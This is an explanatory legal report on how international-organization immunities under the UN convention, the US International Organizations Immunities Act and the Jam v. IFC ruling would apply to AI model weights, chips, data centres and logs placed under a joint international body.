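# International organization immunities and whether AI assets transferred to an international body escape national courts

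## What immunity protects, and what an AI body would hold

An international organization is a body that states create, usually by treaty, and that has its own legal personality, meaning it can sign contracts, own property and bring lawsuits in its own name. Examples include the United Nations and CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for a world AI regulator, uses a three-part definition: the body is founded by an agreement under international law, it has at least three members (sometimes two), and at least one of its organs has a will distinct from theirs. The last part matters most, because an organization that can outvote a member can also do things on that member's territory that the member dislikes.

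Many international organizations have immunities that limit what national courts and officials can do to them. These immunities have had little bearing on most people, but they would matter to more of them if states put AI assets under a joint body: model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), code, training data, usage logs, chips, data centres and the contracts that give access to them. A novelist whose books were used as training data, or a safety regulator who wants to inspect a data centre, would then need to know whether any national court or agency still has power over those assets. "Immunity" is a loose name for several protections, each of which restricts different people.

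### Why states give immunity at all

An international organization has to operate on some state's territory, where that state controls the police, courts and regulators. Suppose several states share a data centre through such an organization and vote to deny one member a new model. If that member hosts the data centre, its courts could freeze the organization's accounts, its inspectors could close the building over a wiring fault, and its tax office could send a very large bill. The host could get its way despite losing the vote. Under immunity, each member gives up these powers over the organization so that no other member can use them either.

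International lawyers express the same idea in terms of function. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for drafting and codifying international law, adopted guidelines on disputes involving international organizations on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Fife (2026) explained in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* that the guideline on immunity opens with the purpose of immunity, which is to protect the organization's independent and effective functioning.

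That reasoning is strong when the opposing party is a member state, but much weaker when it is a caterer with an unpaid invoice, whose claim doesn't threaten the organization's independence. Yet the usual treaty wording bars the caterer's claim too. The drafters knew this, and Fife reported a concern on the committee that readers might take the stated purpose as a limit, so that immunity would cover only the independent performance of official functions. The official commentary will warn against reading it that narrowly. Oyarzabal (2026), another member of the commission, pointed out that disputes with private parties are far more common than disputes with states, and that they bring the organization's immunity into conflict with the private party's access to justice, both of which are established norms.

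### Four protections

The United Nations (1946) convention on its own privileges and immunities contains all four in separate clauses, so it is a good text for telling them apart.

Immunity from suit bars a court from hearing a claim against the organization. Section 2 of the convention gives the UN, its property and its assets immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the UN expressly agrees to give up that immunity, which is called waiver.

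Immunity from execution bars the seizure of property to satisfy a judgment, so it matters only after someone has won a case. Under the same section 2, no waiver can extend to any measure of execution. The UN can therefore agree to a lawsuit, lose it, and keep its money until it chooses to pay. The commission's drafters struck the word "jurisdictional" from their guideline on immunity because, as Fife explained, the word would have left enforcement out.

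Inviolability keeps officials from entering premises, or from searching or taking archives, without consent. It constrains police officers, inspectors and customs agents more often than judges. Section 3 of the United Nations treaty protects premises, and also shields property and assets from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, "wherever located and by whomsoever held". Section 4 covers archives and all documents "belonging to it or held by it". The words "held by it" extend the protection to documents that somebody else owns. For a body that holds a vast store of other people's text and images, those words could matter more than anything else in the treaty.

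Section 18 gives UN officials immunity for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. By analogy, an engineer at an AI body would be protected when training a model as instructed, but not when selling the weights on the side. The most senior officials have the wider immunity of diplomats, and outside experts on a mission are protected for what they do on it. The Secretary-General must waive an official's immunity where it would impede justice and waiver would not harm the UN's interests. Section 2 contains no matching duty to waive the organization's own immunity.

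None of the four cancels an obligation. If an international organization buys electricity and does not pay, it still owes the money, and immunity from suit only removes one forum where the supplier could have claimed it. Waiver would make no sense otherwise, because it lets a court hear a claim for a debt that already exists. Section 29 of the convention also requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract and other private-law disputes. The commission's new guidelines take a similar position for organizations generally, though Fife described the duty as one of conduct, meaning that an organization must provide a way to settle the dispute but need not guarantee that it gets settled.

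CERN's case shows how immunity can leave an obligation without a court to enforce it. People once wanted to stop its largest particle collider because they feared it would create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of how such a lawsuit might go, found that CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from legal process and make its grounds, buildings, documents and archives inviolable. The French treaty requires CERN to lay down rules for contract disputes and to take other disputes to arbitration. But CERN controls the form of that arbitration, so objectors might find it pointless to ask for it. The study also concluded that CERN had no immunity in a US court as the law then stood, so an organization's protection can depend on where it is sued.

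### The assets, one by one

Different claimants want different things from an AI body, so the protection that counts changes with the asset.

| Asset | What an outsider would probably want | Protection that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An order to delete or return them; a copy to test | Immunity from suit; inviolability of archives and property |
| Code | Evidence of how the model works; damages for copying | Inviolability of archives; immunity from suit |
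| Training data | Proof of what went in; deletion | Inviolability of archives; immunity from suit |
| Usage logs | Evidence of what a user or a model did | Inviolability of archives |
| Chips | Seizure to pay a debt | Immunity from execution |
| Data centres | Inspection, a search, seizure | Inviolability of premises; immunity from execution |
| Access contracts | Damages for breach; the fees that customers owe | Immunity from suit; immunity from execution |

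Model weights are hard to classify because treaty drafters in 1946 did not have to decide whether a file of learned numbers is a document, an archive or property. The United Nations convention protects all three, so the classification hardly matters there, but it could decide a case under a charter (the treaty that creates an organization) that protected only "archives".

Weights can also exist in many places at once. If a company sends a copy to an international organization and keeps the original, the original's legal position does not change, and a court can still order the company to delete it. Copies that leave the organization, however, may remain protected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allies with a jointly acquired computing cluster and describes two ways to distribute the resulting model. Users could query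 it remotely, or the partnership could transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each member country. Holding a licence would not in itself give the licensees immunity. But if the partnership were an international organization that still owned the weights, a clause protecting its property "by whomsoever held" might cover the copies on a private company's servers.

A fifth privilege, in section 7 of the UN convention, is relevant to chips. It exempts the organization from customs duties, and from prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports, for articles it needs for official use. Governments restrict exports of advanced AI chips, and a body with the same clause could argue that it may move them across borders without the licence a company would need. Under section 7, however, goods imported under the exemption may be sold in the importing country only on conditions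 agreed with its government.

Unpaid fees that customers owe the body are also property, and a creditor with a judgment might find it easier to ask a court to redirect those payments than to seize servers.

### What the proposals have in mind

People who want a joint AI laboratory usually call it a "CERN for AI". They have thought hard about money, talent and speed, but much less about lawsuits against it.

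The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its first report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues), asked for €30–35 billion over three years and for one talent hub with up to five separate computing hubs. The chapter on legal form in the follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), sets seven requirements: freedom in hiring, mixed public and private funding, commercial applications, shared benefits, public control, full membership for like-minded countries outside the EU, and a quick start. None of the seven concerns lawsuits or immunity. Based on these requirements, the report favours a Joint Undertaking, an entity under EU law for public-private research, over an intergovernmental organization like the original CERN, which it says would take too long to found. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing Joint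 Undertaking, was running ten months after it was proposed.

That choice may well be right, but it also determines where the laboratory's legal protections would come from, and the plan's reasons for it are speed and flexibility. Under the same plan, the laboratory would license models to companies and rent out spare computing capacity, which is the sort of business that produces contract disputes.

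Chatham House, the London policy institute, mentions immunity in one sentence of its essay on the idea and counts it as an advantage. According to the essay, CERN's convention gives it direct government funding and the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organization, which insulate it from political pressure in a way that even national laboratories cannot match. The essay does not discuss lawsuits, but it does warn that testing a company's model may require the ability to copy it, which could damage the company's business. Such a dispute could easily lead to a lawsuit. An earlier paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), suggests a safety laboratory modelled on CERN and the fusion project ITER, with access to models through agreements with developers, and adds that it need not be intergovernmental.

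In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization. That is the classic form of international organization, and the new body's immunities will depend on its founding agreement and its arrangements with China as host. Its stated aims are cooperation and governance, so it may never hold an AI model.

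The European Future AI Initiative is closer to a laboratory. Seven European states and the European Commission launched it on 2 December 2026 with more than €1 billion, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Its legal vehicle is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a form in which EU member states run digital infrastructure together. The European Commission's *Commission to launch Digital Commons EDIC to support sovereign European digital infrastructure* (2025) describes an earlier consortium of this kind, which has its own legal personality and a seat in Paris. Participating countries plan to give the new laboratory up to 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, about what 11,400 GPUs would provide running nonstop. Because the plan gives the laboratory access to the machines without transferring them, the states would presumably still own them.

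CERN itself may be the first international body to hold AI assets. In October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). If CERN ends up owning the model's weights, treaties written to protect a physics laboratory will cover them.

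### A hypothetical organization

None of these bodies combines all the features that make the law difficult, so it helps to invent one. The example organization is hypothetical, and these are its facts:

- It has 12 member states, including the United States.
- Its headquarters are in Geneva.
- It has data centres in Virginia and in France, with 50,000 accelerators in each.
- Its model weights came from a US company that faces a lawsuit over its training data.
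- It earns $200 million a year by selling model access to customers in the United States.
- It stores its usage logs with a US cloud company.

The hypothetical AI body has 100,000 accelerators, nearly nine times as many as European governments plan to offer their new laboratory. The list of its assets doesn't specify what immunity its charter promises or whether the United States has recognized that immunity in domestic law. Whether national courts can reach those assets depends on both.

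Any claim against the example organization raises four questions, best taken in this order.

1. Which rules apply? In the United States the main source is the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 (IOIA), which covers organizations that the President designates by executive order. In Switzerland and France it would probably be a host-state agreement, the treaty between an organization and a country where it has premises.
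2. Who is claiming? A customer has a contract, perhaps with an arbitration clause in it. A stranger whom the model harmed has neither. A prosecutor needs no contract, and a member state has a seat on the council.
3. What do they want? A claim for damages meets immunity from suit, a search warrant meets inviolability, and an attempt to seize chips meets immunity from execution. The subject of the claim matters as well, because since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* an organization under the IOIA can face suit in the United States over some of its commercial activity.
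4. Where are the court and the asset? A judge in Virginia can do little about a server in France, and a treaty binds only the states that joined it.

The people suing the US company over its training data might also want the example organization to delete its copy of the weights in Virginia. They would start with the IOIA and any treaty in force for the United States. They have no contract with the organization. Because they want an order against it, immunity from suit is the first obstacle. If they got past that, they would still need a way to enforce the order inside a building that officials may not enter. For a second copy in France, they would need a French court and would have to begin again with the first question.

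## Establishing which immunity rules apply to the body and its assets

An international organization has immunity in a US court only if a statute or treaty grants it. The Constitution grants none, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told a federal judge in New York. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act (IOIA), the President can designate an organization to receive the same immunity from suit as a foreign government, which has exceptions, including one for commercial activity. A treaty can go further and bar lawsuits altogether, provided US courts apply it directly.

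The people who want the example organization to delete its weights in Virginia therefore need to check for both an executive order and a treaty. If they find neither, they can sue the organization much as they would a foreign company.

### Three conditions in the IOIA

Section 1 of the *International Organizations Immunities Act* (1945) sets three conditions for a body to qualify as an international organization. It must be a public international organization. The United States must participate in it under a treaty, or under an Act of Congress that authorizes the participation or appropriates money for it. The President must also have designated it by executive order.

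Section 1 doesn't define "public international organization", and Presidents have applied the term broadly. The designations listed in OpenJurist's *22 U.S.C. § 288*, the latest from 1994, include both the International Monetary Fund and the International Cotton Institute. An organization with 12 member states and a charter should qualify easily.

An appropriation satisfies the Act's participation requirement, so one line in a spending bill that pays the US share of the body's costs would be enough. But if a President joined an AI body by signature alone, with no Senate vote and no money from Congress, a plaintiff could argue that the United States was not participating in the sense the Act requires, even if it held a seat on the council.

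Designation does not follow automatically from US membership. The International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, was founded in 1960 but was not designated until January 1977, according to the OpenJurist list. An AI body that opened a data centre in Virginia would have no IOIA protection until the President signed an order designating it.

Section 1 also lets the President, by order, withhold or withdraw any privilege, or attach conditions, "in the light of the functions performed" by the organization. INTERPOL, for example, appears on the list with the note "limited privileges". A claimant therefore has to read the order and any later amendments to know which protections apply.

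The President can revoke a designation at any time, for abuse "or for any other reason". The list shows ten revocations, some of them administrative. For example, the 1961 order that ended the Caribbean Commission's designation also designated the Caribbean Organization.

Revoking a working AI body's designation could be more hostile. If the other 11 members of the example organization outvoted the United States, the President could remove the organization's IOIA protection by executive order, the sort of pressure immunity is meant to prevent. The United States might then be in breach of the charter, but the Act would no longer stop a US judge from hearing a case. Section 1 also leaves open what happens to a lawsuit over the organization's actions while the designation was in force.

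### The Board of Peace and CERN

On 16 January 2026 President Trump designated the Board of Peace, an international body that grew out of his plan for Gaza, as a public international organization. The operative part of Executive Order 14375, the White House's *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (2026), is two sentences long. In the preamble, the President finds that the Board meets the IOIA's definition and that the United States participates in it. He cites no treaty providing for US participation and no Act of Congress authorizing or funding it.

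The order's failure to cite a treaty or an Act may not matter, since section 1 doesn't require it to, but it gives anyone who sues the Board an argument. Less than nine months earlier, the U.S. Department of Justice had read section 1 to mean that Congress controls "in the first instance" whether the United States participates, and the President then decides whether to extend immunity. On that reading, a presidential finding can't replace a treaty or an Act, and the plaintiff could ask the government to identify the one it relies on. The government would probably reply that judges should accept the President's finding on a question of foreign relations. The text of section 1 supports the plaintiff's reading, but courts are often reluctant to second-guess a President in this area.

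An AI body can easily avoid this argument by making sure that Congress authorizes or funds US participation before the President signs the order, and that the order cites the relevant law. The Board of Peace order does have one clause worth copying, which preserves any immunity the Board has or later acquires from another source. With that clause, a designation adds to any immunity a treaty provides.

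CERN has a more basic difficulty because the United States is not a member. Representative Castro's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) would let the President extend the IOIA to CERN on terms the President chooses. It would do the same for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Caribbean Community. Each provision would treat the organization as if it met the ordinary participation test. Congress has already made such an exception for the African Union's mission, in a section of the Act that the amendment would also expand.

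The proposed amendment suggests that the President cannot already designate CERN, since it would otherwise have little purpose. This is consistent with *The Black Hole Case*, which concluded in 2009 that CERN had no immunity in a US court. If Congress enacts the amendment, the President would be allowed to designate CERN but would still have to issue an executive order to do so.

So CERN can be immune from suit in Geneva but not in New York. If it comes to own the particle physics model it plans to build with Mistral, its treaties with Switzerland and France won't protect that model in a US court. The European Future AI Initiative would face the same problem, since the United States is not among its founders. A plaintiff would still have to show that the US court had jurisdiction over a defendant based in Europe, but the same is true in a suit against any foreign company.

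### Treaties that US courts apply directly

A treaty can give an organization immunity in US courts without an executive order if the treaty is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without a further statute from Congress. Many treaties that the United States has ratified are not self-executing. They bind the country toward other states, but a private party can't rely on them in court.

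Article 105 of the UN Charter entitles the organization to the immunities it needs for its purposes, but US courts don't treat the Charter as self-executing. The convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, which the United States ratified in 1970, sets out these immunities in more detail. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *Brzak v. United Nations* (2010) that this convention is self-executing and gives the UN absolute immunity.

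The convention gives much stronger protection than the IOIA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the President can revoke immunity granted under the IOIA but not under the convention, and the convention's immunity probably covers even commercial acts. Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) explains that the convention controls where the two conflict. An AI body protected by such a treaty could sell model access in the United States, break its contracts, and still have the resulting lawsuits dismissed unless it waived immunity.

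Few bodies have this protection, however. The convention covers the UN and its organs, but not the specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization, which states set up by separate treaties and then linked to the UN. Those agencies have their own convention, which the United States never ratified, so in US courts they generally depend on the IOIA. The Pan American Health Organization does too. Cuban doctors sued it over forced labour in a case that reached the D.C. Circuit (2022).

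Whether Americans can sue an AI body could therefore depend on how it is created. If the UN General Assembly created it by resolution as one of its own organs, the body could claim absolute immunity in the United States without an executive order. If states created it by treaty as a specialized agency, it would ordinarily need an executive order designating it under the IOIA, and its US customers could then rely on the IOIA's exceptions to immunity to sue it.

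The example organization is not part of the UN, so it would have to rely on its own charter. Even if the charter copied the UN convention word for word, a US court would still ask whether its immunity clause was self-executing. Judges start with the text, but they also consider what the President and the Senate understood when they approved the treaty, as the United States (2026) set out in a statement to a court in Washington. If the Senate had approved the charter on the understanding that Congress would pass a law to carry it out, and Congress never did, the organization would still need a designation.

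### The fight over UNRWA

UNRWA, the UN agency that runs schools and clinics for Palestinian refugees, has become the main test of how far the UN convention reaches. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Accusing UN Agency of Aiding Hamas Attack* reports that in *Estate of Siman Tov v. UNRWA*, dozens of Israelis accused the agency of funnelling more than $1 billion that aided Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. No US President has specifically designated UNRWA under the IOIA, so its defence rested on its status as a subsidiary organ of the UN, a body that a main UN organ creates to help with its work.

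On 30 July 2024 the Biden administration told the court that UNRWA was absolutely immune. The Trump administration reversed that position before the same court on 24 April 2025, although neither the convention nor the statute had changed.

The U.S. Department of Justice's new argument started from the General Assembly's powers. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly discusses, recommends, commissions studies and approves budgets. The department argued that the Assembly can't delegate powers it doesn't have, so it can't create an organ that runs schools and hospitals for a whole population. The department also pointed to UNRWA's separate staff rules, its power to make contracts in its own name, and the voluntary contributions that supply over 90% of its core funding. It warned that if the UN's own label were decisive, the UN could "manufacture immunity at will" and bypass the President's control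 under the IOIA.

UNRWA's defenders had answers to most of these arguments. Transnational Litigation Blog's *On UNRWA's Immunity* cites advisory opinions in which the International Court of Justice held that the UN has implied powers beyond those its Charter lists. In a 1962 opinion, the court rejected the idea that the General Assembly may only discuss and recommend. The post also argues that voluntary funding, separate contracts and separate staff rules are normal for the UN's operational agencies, which remain legally part of the UN.

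Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case on 30 September 2025. She found that the convention's text unambiguously covered UNRWA, and she gave little weight to either administration's letter, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*. Courts usually respect the government's reading of a treaty, but they don't have to adopt it. The commentary agrees with the result but faults her for putting the burden of proof on the plaintiffs, since the defendant normally has to establish immunity.

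The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit (No. 25-2837). Three former US attorneys general joined a brief supporting them in January 2026. Holtzman Vogel's *Motion of Former National Security and Foreign Policy Officials* (2026) asked the court to defer to the executive branch on diplomacy and national security. The government filed its own brief against immunity. The appeal was still pending in April 2026.

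Another group of plaintiffs sued UNRWA on 31 July 2025, and that case is now before a federal court in Washington. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which is defending UNRWA's US fundraising partner, lists filings on immunity through April 2026 on its case page, *Estate of Sivan Sha'arabany, et al. v. UNRWA USA National Committee Inc*. The government's statement in the case is slightly narrower than its 2025 letter. The government now accepts that the convention covers subsidiary organs, which it had earlier called "not a given", but still denies that UNRWA is one. It also suggests that UN bodies with more typical functions, or closer ties to the Assembly, have a stronger claim to immunity.

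UNRWA (2026) replied that the convention has no test based on what an organ does. US courts have upheld the immunity of the UN's refugee agency, children's fund and development programme, which together have more than 50,000 personnel and do more than deliberate. The government had supported immunity in nearly all of those cases. UNRWA has the stronger argument, because the government has not yet explained why one Assembly organ can properly feed children but another cannot properly run a school.

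A UN computing centre would face the same dispute. Training models and operating data centres are further from debate and recommendation than most of what the UN does, so a government that wanted to expose such a centre to lawsuits could reuse the argument already made. If the Second Circuit accepts that argument, states should not rely on a General Assembly resolution to protect an AI laboratory in the United States.

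### When the United States stops paying or leaves

No court in the UNRWA litigation has decided whether an organization remains eligible for designation under the IOIA after the United States stops funding it. President Trump ordered an end to US funding for UNRWA in February 2025. In a footnote to its April letter, the Department of Justice said it was "not apparent" how UNRWA could still be eligible, since the Act requires US participation. Judge Torres did not need to decide this, because she had already found UNRWA immune under the convention. The United States repeated the argument in Washington in 2026, saying it was hard to see how the country participates in UNRWA other than by funding it.

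The argument is fairly strong for UNRWA, which has no founding treaty that the United States could join. It would be weaker against the example organization. Under Section 1, participation can be based on a treaty or an Act of Congress, and a member that withholds its dues is still a party to the treaty. It probably also keeps its vote, unless the charter suspends voting rights for non-payment.

Full withdrawal is a harder case because section 1 defines an international organization as one in which the United States "participates", in the present tense. A plaintiff could therefore argue that protection ends on the day the United States leaves. The organization would answer that section 1 provides for a body to lose its status by presidential revocation, and that the order stands until then.

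Past practice gives some support to an organization's claim that it keeps its immunity after the United States withdraws. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 1984 and did not return until 2003. The list of designations, which runs to 1994, still includes UNESCO and records no revocation. Presidents have also revoked designations for organizations that no longer existed, which would have been unnecessary if the status lapsed by itself. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, dissolved in 1977 and lost its designation in January 1978. But keeping a name on a list takes no effort, and it doesn't show that a judge would dismiss a lawsuit because of it. An AI body should assume that its IOIA immunity becomes open to challenge once the United States withdraws.

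A member's withdrawal from the charter would also weaken any immunity that depends on the charter's text. How quickly the immunity weakened would depend on the withdrawal clause, including whether members had agreed to keep protecting assets already on their territory.

### Which assets belong to the organization

Even with the right order or treaty in place, the protection may not cover everything in the data centre. The UN convention protects the organization and "its property and assets wherever located and by whomsoever held". Section 2 of the IOIA uses almost the same words.

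The word "its" limits the immunity to property that belongs to the organization. The rest of the phrase makes it irrelevant where that property is or who holds it, but chips lent to the organization still belong to the lender. The rulings on UNRWA didn't depend on this wording, so applying it to AI assets means reasoning from the text, and a court could disagree. Neither law has a special test for ownership, so a judge would probably use ordinary property, contract and copyright law.

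If the example organization bought its 100,000 accelerators, they are its property in both countries. Sending 500 of them to a repair company in Texas would not change that. In a US statute, the phrase "wherever located" determines how US courts treat the chips in France, but a French court would apply the rules in force in France.

Money owed to the organization is also property. Its US customers pay $200 million a year, and a payment company might hold some of that for a few days before passing it on. If the payment company only collects on the organization's behalf, the money should count as the organization's property held by someone else. But when a reseller buys access wholesale and charges its own customers, what those customers pay belongs to the reseller.

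**Licensed assets.** What the organization owns depends on whether the US company that supplied the weights sold or licensed them. If the company sold all its rights, the organization owns the weights to the extent the company could transfer them. Under a licence, the company keeps the underlying rights. The organization owns the licence, which is a contract right, and perhaps the drives that hold its copy.

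A court could then hear a case against the company about the rights it kept and order it to end the licence, although making the organization delete its copy would be a separate matter. The contract should also settle who owns the new weights if the organization trains the model further, because after a year of such training both the original owner and the organization might have a serious claim to them.

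Training data is similar. If the organization owns a disk holding a copy of a novel, the disk may be immune as the organization's property, but the copyright still belongs to the novelist. A separate clause on archives may protect the file from officials regardless of who owns it.

**Lent assets.** Suppose France lends the organization 10,000 accelerators for the Virginia data centre and keeps title to them. The phrase "by whomsoever held" doesn't help, because it covers property the organization owns, and France owns these chips. The FSIA's rules for the property of foreign states would still give them some protection. Chips lent by the US government would be protected as US government property, while chips lent by a private company would have neither protection.

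A loan of chips therefore changes whose immunity applies, which exceptions apply, and who can waive the immunity. The organization owns its right to use the chips and could object to a seizure on that ground, but its position would be weaker than if it owned the hardware. The European Future AI Initiative may end up in a similar position with the public computers it uses.

**Assets with a contractor.** The example organization stores its usage logs with a US cloud company. The phrase "by whomsoever held" fits this situation best, provided the contract makes the organization the owner of the logs. The cloud company owns the servers and its own records, such as invoices and security alerts about the account.

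The phrase protects the logs but gives the cloud company no immunity of its own, so a plaintiff could still sue the company for its own conduct. Good contracts would make these distinctions clearer by naming the owner of each type of record and requiring the organization's data to be kept separate from everyone else's.

### Decision table for a US court

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
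| Does a self-executing treaty in force for the United States cover the organization? | Apply the immunity in its text, which may be absolute. Check the IOIA for anything extra. | Look for an executive order under the IOIA. |
| Has the President designated the organization, without revoking the order? | Check US participation and read the order for limits. | There is no IOIA immunity. |
| Does the United States participate under a treaty or an Act of Congress? | The designation has a sound basis. | The designation is open to challenge, unless Congress made a special exception. |
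| Does the order withhold or limit any protection? | Apply only what remains. | Apply the full IOIA protections, with their exceptions. |
| Does the organization own the asset? | The property clause applies, even if a contractor has the asset. | Check the owner's own immunity, the organization's right to use the asset, and any clause on archives or premises. |

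## Suits over commercial dealings after Jam v. International Finance Corporation

An organization that the President has designated under the IOIA, and that no treaty protects further, has the "same immunity from suit" as a foreign government. From 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington read those words as granting almost complete immunity. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2019 in Jam, a case about a power plant in India. Such an organization can now be sued in the United States over some of its US business. The example organization does a lot of US business, selling model access to customers there.

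The plaintiffs who won the *Jam* ruling never got a trial. They had shown that the International Finance Corporation could lose its immunity over commercial activity in the United States, but the damage they complained of had happened in India.

### The power plant in Gujarat

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies in developing countries. In 2008 it lent $450 million to the Indian company Coastal Gujarat Power Limited to help build a coal-fired power plant in the state of Gujarat. The loan agreement included a plan to protect the surrounding area, and the IFC could withdraw its support if the company didn't follow it.

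The IFC's internal audit found that the company had not followed the project's environmental plan and that the IFC had supervised the project badly. The IFC still took no steps to force the company to comply, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2017). People living nearby alleged that warm water from the cooling system had killed the marine life they fished for, that salt water had seeped into the groundwater, and that coal dust was blowing off an open conveyor onto their land.

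In 2015 a local village and a group of farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington for negligence, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract. *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), a case note in the American Journal of International Law, explains that they sued in the United States because the IFC is immune from suit in India. The trial court dismissed the case, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2017. Both courts followed a 1998 precedent, *Atkinson v. Inter-American Development Bank*, which gave international organizations the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945.

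Judge Cornelia Pillard accepted that *Atkinson* bound her but thought it was wrong. She gave the example of the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, whose only members are the United States and Canada. Americans could sue Canada over its business dealings in the United States, but not the commission over the same conduct. Under *Atkinson*, 12 governments that could each be sued for selling AI services could avoid suit by selling them through a joint organization.

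### The "same immunity" as of when?

In 1945 US courts gave foreign governments almost complete immunity, usually at the State Department's request. The department changed its policy in 1952, explaining that governments were doing more business and that the people who dealt with them needed access to courts. In 1976 Congress wrote the newer approach into the FSIA, which lists exceptions to immunity, including one for commercial activity. These changes affected international organizations only if the IOIA referred to current law rather than the law of 1945.

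The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–1 in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* on 27 February 2019 that current law governs the immunity of international organizations. Justice Kavanaugh took no part.

Chief Justice Roberts based the majority opinion on the IOIA's wording. Congress had tied international organizations' immunity to that of foreign governments instead of fixing a level of protection, which it could easily have done by granting "absolute immunity" or naming a date. Elsewhere in the IOIA, Congress made organizations' property immune from search without comparing them to anyone. Roberts likened the immunity provision to a civil rights law of 1866 that gives every citizen the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens", which nobody takes to mean only the rights white citizens had in 1866.

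The drafting history supports his argument. As Pillard had noted in 2017, the original House bill granted immunity from suit without comparing it to the immunity of governments. The Senate thought this was "a little too broad" and substituted the present text.

Roberts found further support in the reference canon, a rule of thumb for reading statutes that refer to other law. Courts apply the current law when a statute refers to a general subject, but if it cites another statute by title or section number, they apply that statute as it stood when the legislature made the reference. The IOIA refers to the immunity of foreign governments in general, so under the canon courts apply the immunity law in force when a case arises.

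*Atkinson* recognized the canon but did not apply it. The court reasoned that because the President can withhold or limit an organization's immunity, Congress must have wanted the President to make any updates to immunity. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that this power applies to one organization at a time and can coexist with a general rule that changes over time.

Justice Breyer, the lone dissenter, thought the wording didn't settle the question, because "as is enjoyed" doesn't specify when. He looked instead at what Congress was trying to do in 1945. The United States had just joined several new organizations that expected broad immunity, and some of them bought goods on a large scale. One was the wartime relief agency UNRRA, which shipped food and clothing to people freed from Nazi rule. The United States had joined on the condition that UNRRA spend an amount equal to 67% of its budget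 on American goods and services. Breyer doubted that Congress meant to give such a body immunity and then let most of it disappear when the State Department changed its policy on foreign governments' immunity.

He also objected that, under the majority's rule, the President can reduce an organization's immunity under the IOIA but cannot raise it above what a foreign government gets. If a lawsuit threatened to wreck an organization's work, neither the President nor a judge could use the Act to give it more immunity.

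Roberts has the better argument about the statute's wording, but Breyer's objection is serious for anyone planning an AI body. An executive order alone can never give such a body full immunity.

### The IFC's warning about other members' decisions

The IFC argued that letting one member's courts hear these cases would let that member "second-guess the collective decisions of the others", and that damages would make its work more expensive. It also argued that because development banks exist to lend and invest, plaintiffs might treat nearly everything they do as commercial, which isn't true of a government.

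The majority called these concerns "inflated". Roberts wrote that the IOIA supplies only default rules, and that an organization's charter can set a different level of immunity. The UN's convention and the charter of the International Monetary Fund do so, whereas the IFC's charter doesn't grant it absolute immunity. He added that some development lending might not be commercial, and that a plaintiff would still have to connect the case to the United States.

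The majority in Jam said that an organization's charter can specify a different level of immunity, but Breyer noted in dissent that such a clause may not be self-executing. It may need a statute to take effect in US courts, as the International Monetary Fund's clause has. An organization founded decades ago on the assumption that the IOIA already protected it would need a new agreement with the United States, and perhaps a new statute. A future AI body would be in a much better position because its founders can choose its level of immunity before anyone has a claim.

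Critics of the ruling object instead that the rules for governments suit international organizations badly. EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* (2020) points out that international organizations have immunity to protect their functions. If an organization's main function is commercial, a national court could interfere with what its members created it to do, while people harmed by its non-commercial work would gain nothing. Both effects would apply to an AI laboratory that trains models for its members and sells access to the public.

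### Three ways to connect a case to the United States

The commercial activity exception has three clauses, which the D.C. Circuit's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) sets out in full. A court can hear a case that is "based upon" any of the following:

1. A commercial activity that the organization carries on in the United States. The example organization's sales of model access from Virginia to US customers would qualify.
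2. An act in the United States connected with the organization's commercial activity elsewhere. Engineers in Virginia might install a faulty update for a paid service that the organization runs from France.
3. An act outside the United States, connected with commercial activity elsewhere, that causes a direct effect in the United States. Staff in Geneva might cancel a service run from France, and a factory in Ohio that relied on it might stop work.

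The third clause played no part in *Jam*, so the case offers little help with how direct an effect has to be.

Each clause requires commercial activity. The Supreme Court's test comes from *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), which Roberts and Breyer both cited. An activity is commercial if it is the type of thing a private party does in trade or commerce. Courts consider the nature of the transaction and ignore its purpose, so a government that buys army boots, or even bullets, is engaging in commerce, although only governments have armies to equip.

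Selling model access easily meets this test because private AI companies do it every day. It wouldn't matter if the organization spent the income on safety research or if its charter described the service as a contribution to peace.

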